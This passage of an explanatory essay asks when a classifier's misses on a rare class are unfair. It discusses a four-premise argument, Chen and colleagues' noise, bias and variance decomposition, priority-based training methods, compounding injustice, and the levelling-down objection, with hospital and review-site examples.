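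Using a separate cut-off for each group has two practical drawbacks that changes to training avoid or reduce. The service must know each person's group whenever it makes a decision, whereas a fairness term or extra training examples require that information only during development. Setting each cut-off also requires enough examples of the rare class from that group, and one urgent message in Welsh isn't enough to set the cut-off for Welsh.

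## Is unequal detection unfair?

A classifier can miss most members of a rare class without anyone having acted unfairly. Calling the misses unfair takes an argument about what people owe one another, and one version of it has four premises:

1. The misses harm the people whom the classifier misses.
2. The misses fall predictably on the same people.
3. The misses result from choices of data, loss or cut-off that could have been different.
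4. No sufficient reason justifies those choices.

If all four are true of a system, it treats the members of the rare class unfairly. The argument doesn't require equal recall for every class or group. It resembles Lazar and Stone's view, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve its accuracy for that group without unreasonably worsening predictions for the advantaged group.

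### Who is harmed, and how often

Premise 1 is false for some classes. A fraudster benefits when a classifier misses the fraud, so complaints of unfairness in fraud detection come mostly from innocent people the classifier flags.

A classifier that misses a patient's disease may leave the patient worse off even if doctors seldom recognised the disease before the hospital bought the classifier, because doctors who rely on it may stop looking once it finds nothing. Patients may also have a claim to a reasonable effort at diagnosis, whatever happened in the past. Philosophers call this kind of complaint non-comparative, because it concerns what a person is due regardless of how others fare. A comparative complaint is that someone else gets better treatment.

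The distinction helps answer the objection to premise 2 that a class is not a social group. The objection is right about many classes. Urgent messages, for example, come from different customers each week, so if the support service's classifier has lower recall on them than on routine messages, no group of people suffers and the misses are ordinary error. But a person with a chronic disease belongs to the class at every visit. Suppose recall on the disease is 60%. After three visits, about 6% of these patients are still undetected if the classifier misses a random 40% each time, compared with 40% if it misses the same patients each time. Those patients have a non-comparative complaint even if they have nothing in common except the disease. Some scholars would call it a complaint of injustice and keep the word "fairness" for comparisons, but that choice of word doesn't change what the hospital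 owes the patients.

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, objects to judging justice by group averages because distributive justice is concerned with individuals, and averages ignore how harms and benefits are spread within each group. If that is right, a recall gap between two groups doesn't by itself prove injustice. But the same point supports the patients, since individuals can suffer injustice without belonging to a recognised social group.

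### Could the misses have been avoided?

Some members of a rare class look exactly like non-members in the available data, so no classifier can tell them apart. In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the philosopher Derek Parfit quotes John Rawls's view that if a situation is unalterable, "the question of justice does not arise". On that view, premise 3 fails for misses that nobody could have prevented.

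Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to separate the sources of a gap in error between two groups. Imagine training the same kind of classifier many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size. For any case, the main prediction is the answer most of these classifiers give. The optimal prediction is the one most likely to be right, given everything the data record about the case. Each group's error then has three parts:

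- Noise is the error that remains even with the optimal prediction.
- Bias is the error that arises where the main prediction differs from the optimal one. (This is a statistical term and doesn't imply prejudice.)
- Variance is the error that arises because individual classifiers depart from the main prediction.

Chen and colleagues prove that the gap between groups 0 and 1 is

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

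where N, B and V are each group's noise, bias and variance. The formula also works for misses alone. The support service's figures might look like this:

| Source of misses | Urgent messages in Welsh | Other urgent messages | Gap | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 10% | 10% | 0 points | New information about each case |
| Bias | 15% | 5% | 10 points | A more suitable model |
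| Variance | 20% | 5% | 15 points | More urgent messages in Welsh |
| Total | 45% | 20% | 25 points | |

More examples of the same kind reduce variance. They can't reduce noise, and they reduce bias only if the model is flexible enough to use them.

In one case study, Chen and colleagues trained a random forest on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, without giving it anyone's sex. It missed 45% of the high-earning women and 39% of the high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in miss rates by 40%. The researchers extended the trend and estimated that a gap of about four percentage points would remain even with unlimited data.

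Chen and colleagues then looked for people about whom the data might lack useful information. Among executives and managers, the forest missed 41% of the high-earning women but only 16% of the high-earning men. They suggest that the recorded variables explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that more detailed job categories might help. If they are right, some of the noise is avoidable, because it depends on which variables were recorded.

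It is hard to show that particular misses are unavoidable. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that researchers often can't estimate noise or bias directly, because they don't have the optimal classifier to compare with. In the census study, for example, one method put the noise for men at no more than 4%, while another put it at no less than 10%.

In the earlier example of groups A and B, the classifier's probabilities are exact, but the most accurate cut-offs leave a recall gap of 36 points because the class is rarer in B. The classifier has no bias or variance, so the whole gap counts as noise. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, closing the gap requires either new information or more bias or variance. Using A's cut-off on the evidence for both groups would close the gap without new data. Lowering B's cut-off in this way counts as adding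 bias, because the optimal prediction in their proof treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Closing the gap this way therefore reduces accuracy, but the misses are still avoidable.

### Is there a good enough reason?

A hospital might admit that it chose the cut-off and defend the choice by saying that it reflects how common the disease is. Some philosophers connect fairness with accurate probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hedden argues that a risk score must match the observed frequency in every group, so that it means the same for everyone. Eva argues that each group's average score should follow its true prevalence. On either view, a low score for a rare disease is fair if it is correct.

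But even when a probability is correct, the choice of cut-off also depends on the harm done by misses and false alarms. A hospital can correctly report a 9% chance of a disease and still order a test. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* suggests that in some cases where prevalence differs, it may be right to give up calibration too. One can object to a harmful cut-off without accepting this, because moving a cut-off doesn't change the probabilities.

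A better defence is that higher recall burdens people the classifier wrongly flags. In group B, using A's cut-off adds nearly five false alarms for each extra class member found. That may be acceptable if a false alarm leads to a short phone call. If a false alarm stops an innocent family's benefits, as could happen in welfare-fraud investigations, the harm may justify accepting more misses.

Babic and Johnson King propose testing whether a decision-maker cares equally about two groups by comparing the ratio of false alarms to misses in each. They treat a difference as initial evidence of unfairness. The test is unreliable when the groups have different prevalence. With a shared cut-off of 1.10, groups A and B have the same recall and false positive rate, but the ratio is about 0.3 in A and 3.3 in B, only because their prevalence differs.

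### Three ways to set priorities

Suppose a hospital can afford to improve its detection of only one of two equally serious diseases. The common disease affects 1,000 patients a year, and the improvement would raise recall from 80% to 85%, finding 50 more cases a year. The rare disease affects 50 patients a year, and the improvement would raise recall from 20% to 60%, finding 20 more.

If the hospital aims to minimise total harm, it should choose the common disease. Patients with the rare disease can then complain that it gave no weight to how poor their chances already were, but not that it ignored them, since it counted each of them as much as anyone else.

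Giving priority to the worst-off group favours the rare disease. Rawls's difference principle favours the arrangement that is best for the worst-off group, and *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, which gives a small group little weight. The paper's method instead tries to reduce the average loss of whichever group has the highest, even when nobody knows who belongs to which group.

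To do this, they assume a minimum size for the smallest group. Their method ignores every training example whose loss is below a threshold η and counts each of the rest as (loss − η)², so examples with large losses have the most influence on training. With a suitable η, this minimises an upper limit on the average loss of every group of at least the assumed size.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on software that suggests the next word as someone types. They paid 1,000 people to copy tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English. When African-American English was the minority dialect, the method raised its users' estimated median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to continue from 70% to 85%. Results for Standard American English fell slightly. The participants weren't necessarily speakers of the dialect they copied, so the test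 is only indirect evidence about the people the method should help.

The examples with the largest losses may not belong to the worst-off people. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) defines the worst-off as the fixed share of training examples on which the model does worst. Some of those examples may have wrong labels. If half of the "urgent" labels are false, as in the earlier example, the method could concentrate on fitting the mistakes. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that noisy data weaken their guarantee and consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions.

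Absolute priority also has implausible results. It would make the hospital choose the rare disease even if that found only one more patient and choosing the common disease would find 50 more. A weaker version gives extra weight to people with worse prospects. In the hospital's case, it favours the rare disease if finding a patient with it counts for more than two and a half times as much as finding one with the common disease. Before the result is known, a patient with the rare disease has a 20% chance of detection, compared with 80% for the common disease. That difference seems a good reason for some extra weight, though not unlimited weight, even though missed patients are equally ill with either disease.

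Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, asks instead whether the decision would make an earlier injustice worse. Hellman's example is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse. The abuse raises her risk of dying, so an insurer that sets accurate prices will charge her more for life insurance. According to Hellman, this compounds the injustice because the insurer bases its decision on the abuse or its direct effects, and the decision adds to the harm. Stronger reasons can outweigh the duty to avoid this, but the insurer has to take the duty into account.

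Suppose the rare disease in the hospital example mainly affects people whom doctors unjustly refused to test. The records then contain few confirmed cases, and a classifier trained on them misses more of these people. Hellman's duty would give the hospital an additional reason to improve detection of the disease. Correcting the records might not fulfill the duty, because accurate data can also reflect injustice, as Amy's risk does. If the disease is rare purely by chance, the patients have suffered a misfortune rather than an injustice, and Hellman leaves open whether there is also a duty not to compound misfortune.

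One abstract in *Abstracts Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness Nov 2020* questions whether compounding a past injustice wrongs the individual, and puts more weight on whether decisions will sustain patterns of inequality. On that view, the hospital would consider who will go undiagnosed in the future as well as how the records came about.

These approaches support different hospital budgets but often the same decision about a cut-off. If a developer has left the cut-off at 50% for a treatable disease and the follow-up test is cheap and safe, lowering the cut-off reduces total harm, helps the patients with the worst chances and avoids adding to any earlier injustice. So in that case, premise 4 is true on all three views.

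### Equality that helps nobody

If unequal recall is unfair, a hospital could apparently become fairer by missing more patients in the group it serves better. Parfit calls this kind of problem the Levelling Down Objection. If inequality is bad in itself, blinding everyone who can see would in one way be an improvement, even though it would help no blind person.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes hypothetical software that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients than for white ones. Its developers first flag more borderline cases among Black patients, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. A gap in recall remains when they reach the most false alarms they will accept. They can still close it by no longer flagging some white patients, but then the software misses more cancers and no Black patient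 benefits.

Requiring equal recall doesn't rule this out, because the requirement doesn't specify how high recall should be. Developers usually pick the most accurate classifier that meets the requirement, and for a rare class that can mean very low recall. In the earlier example, class members average +1 in group A and +0.5 in B, everyone else averages −1, and the class makes up 1% of each group. With the most accurate cut-off for each group, recall is 10% in A and 1% in B. If the groups are the same size, the most accurate way to equalise recall gives 2.6% in both. With 100,000 people in each group, the classifier would then find about 15 more class members in B and about 70 fewer in A.

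Mittelstadt and colleagues report that *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) found that most fairness methods for images made recall more equal by lowering it for every group. The recall gap alone would not show this, so readers need each group's recall before and after the correction.

Philosophers disagree about how much the objection proves. Many egalitarians also value people's welfare, so they can say that levelling down is worse overall. Parfit (2012) replies that they must still call it better in one respect, which he finds implausible. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* argues that egalitarians can resist the objection. On another kind of egalitarian view, people who are worse off have a claim to be raised to the level of others but no claim that others be brought down, so the objection doesn't apply.

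The four premises avoid the objection in a similar way, because they concern avoidable misses rather than inequality itself. If a classifier were deliberately made to miss more patients in group A, those patients would have a complaint of their own. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require recall in every group to reach a set level. If recall is 60% in A and 40% in B, a 60% minimum requires detecting more patients in B without changing recall in A. The extra false alarms this causes in B would still need to be justified.

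### A rare disease and a rare emotion

In the earlier example, a program misses a rare disease because it reports only the most likely diagnosis. If the disease is treatable, missing it does serious harm, and the program misses it in the same people at every visit until someone diagnoses them. The program could avoid these misses by also listing less likely diagnoses.

Whether the misses are justified depends on the follow-up test. If the test is cheap and safe, the hospital has no good reason to leave the disease off the list, and doing so is unfair to the patients it misses. If the test is dangerous, the risk to patients without the disease may justify leaving it off. If no test existed and the early symptoms were identical to those of a cold, the misses would be unfortunate but not unfair.

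Suppose a film website labels reviews by emotion, and its classifier never recognises grief because it had only three examples to learn from. The website could have collected more examples, so premise 3 is true. But a miss only leaves a review out of a list that few readers will open, and next week's reviews about grief will probably have different authors. The cost of labelling thousands more reviews is enough to justify not doing it. A recall of zero on grief is therefore a fault in the product but isn't unfair, even though a recall of 50% on a treatable disease can be.

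The verdict on the website would change if its errors repeatedly harmed the same people. Chen and colleagues found a possible case when they predicted book ratings from review text. The average squared error was 0.36 for books by women and 0.22 for books by men. If a shop used such predictions to decide which books to promote, the errors could repeatedly affect the same authors' incomes. Squared error doesn't show whether predictions were too low or too high, so the shop would have to check whether they put women at a disadvantage. The researchers' results suggest that collecting more reviews of books by the less represented gender might eliminate the gap. If women were losing sales, the shop would need a good reason not to collect those reviews.
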